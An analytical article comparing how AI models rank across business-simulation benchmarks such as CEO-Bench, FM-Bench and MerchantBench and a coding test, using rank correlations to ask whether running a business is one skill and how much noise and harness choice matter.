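|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2 | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3 | 9 | −6 | 36 |
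| Qwen3.7-Max | 4 | 5 | −1 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 5 | 10 | −5 | 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 6 | 8 | −2 | 4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7 | 11 | −4 | 16 |
| GLM-5.2 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 9 | 2 | 7 | 49 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 10 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11 | 7 | 4 | 16 |

The squared differences add up to 180, so the rank correlation is

1 − (6 × 180) / (11 × 120) = 1 − 1,080/1,320 ≈ 0.18

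With eleven models, a correlation has to reach about 0.62 to pass the usual test of statistical significance. The true value could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.7, which includes both no relationship and a fairly strong one. Fable 5 came first in both simulations, but the same model would top two unrelated rankings of eleven models one time in eleven.

The two benchmarks also score models differently. CEO-Bench ranks them by the best of three runs in one simulated market, which favours models that occasionally do very well, while FM-Bench uses the average over three different worlds, which favours consistency. Chen and colleagues don't list the average final cash for CEO-Bench, but they do list the average number of days each model's company survived. Ranking the models by survival instead hardly changes the correlation with FM-Bench, which becomes 0.15, but it changes the CEO-Bench ranking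 a great deal. Kimi K2.6 rises from ninth to joint first because it never went bankrupt, and GPT-5.6 Sol falls from second to eighth because it went bankrupt twice. The correlation between the two ways of ranking the same CEO-Bench runs is only 0.39.

Small differences in cash also have a large effect on the correlation. The models ranked fifth to ninth in CEO-Bench all finished their best runs with between $44,000 and $75,000, having lost more than 90% of the original $1 million. Treating them as tied raises the correlation with FM-Bench from 0.18 to 0.38. Leaving out Kimi K2.6 instead raises it to 0.35. Neither result is significant, but the size of these changes shows that the exact figure means little.

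### Adding a coding test

Both rankings can be compared with coding scores, preferably from one evaluator who tested all the models the same way. Ruby on Rails (2026), the website of a popular web application framework, published such scores in September. Each score is the share of 63 runs, spread over 21 tasks, that the model completed. Only five of the eleven models appear in the results, so the table ranks those five against each other.

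| Model | Coding score | Coding rank | CEO-Bench, best run | CEO-Bench, average survival | FM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 90% | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84% | 2 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 79% | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 70% | 4 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | 67% | 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Correlation with coding | | | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.6 |

In CEO-Bench, where agents run a company by writing Python, the five models rank in exactly the same order by best run as they do by coding skill, which would happen by chance only once in 120 times. The relationship disappears when the models are ranked by average survival across the same runs. Better programmers may be able to reach higher profits without being any safer from bankruptcy, but with five models, the pattern could just as easily be an accident.

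The correlation of 0.6 with FM-Bench is also weak evidence, since two unrelated rankings of five models would agree at least that well about 18% of the time. It is harder to interpret because the coding test omits Kimi K2.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which had two of the largest differences between the simulations.

The coding ranking isn't certain either. Sonnet 5 and GLM-5.2 were only two successful runs apart. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a different order for the leaders, with GPT-5.6 Sol first on its index of coding agents, ahead of Fable 5. It ran Sol in Codex and Fable 5 in Claude Code, so the harnesses may account for some of the difference.

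### Three explanations for the weak agreement

The simplest explanation is noise. Wang and colleagues ran the same 15 models against scripted rivals and in the Arena, their shared league, and the correlation between the two rankings, calculated from their tables, is 0.58. The Arena is a different contest, so an exact repeat of the original test would probably agree better. Still, the figure gives a rough idea of how much noise could hide. A standard approximation is

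observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √(r₁ × r₂)

where r₁ and r₂ are each test's correlation with a repeat of itself. If both were 0.58, two tests of exactly the same skill would show a correlation of only about 0.58. An observed value of 0.18 would then suggest a true one of about 0.3. Correcting for noise this way does nothing to narrow the wide range that comes from having only eleven models.

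The harness is another possible cause. A model that is good at writing its own analysis programs can use that skill in CEO-Bench but not in FM-Bench, which offers only ready-made tools. Coding scores would then predict success in CEO-Bench even if the model's business judgment were ordinary.

Management may also be more than one skill. Six of the models also ran the online shop in MerchantBench. When each model is ranked by its result with its better harness, the shop ranking correlates at 0.71 with CEO-Bench but only 0.14 with FM-Bench. The shop and the software company both involve setting prices and attracting customers, while the football club depends more on contracts, bids and slow investments, so perhaps models differ in which of these they do well. Programming is unlikely to explain the agreement between the shop and the software company, because several models in the shop never used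 its coding tools. With only six models, though, even the 0.71 correlation isn't statistically significant.

More runs would help separate these explanations. Researchers could give 20 or more models released within six months of each other a coding test, a general reasoning test and several simulated businesses to run. Each model would run each business many times, using the same harness throughout. If results were consistent across repeats of the same simulation but not across different simulations, management would look like several skills. If results were consistent across all the simulations, and coding scores did not improve predictions based on general reasoning scores, coding skill would be useful mainly as a sign of general ability.

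Training choices could distort such a comparison. Epoch AI cites some evidence that developers of models with downloadable weights optimise more aggressively for benchmarks, which could give a model a higher coding rank than its actual skill justifies. Developers can also change one skill without the other, as Petersson thinks Anthropic did when it dropped part of Claude Opus 4.8's business training. A buyer couldn't detect that kind of change from a coding score. If developers start training heavily on management, a relationship found in this year's models might not hold for next year's.
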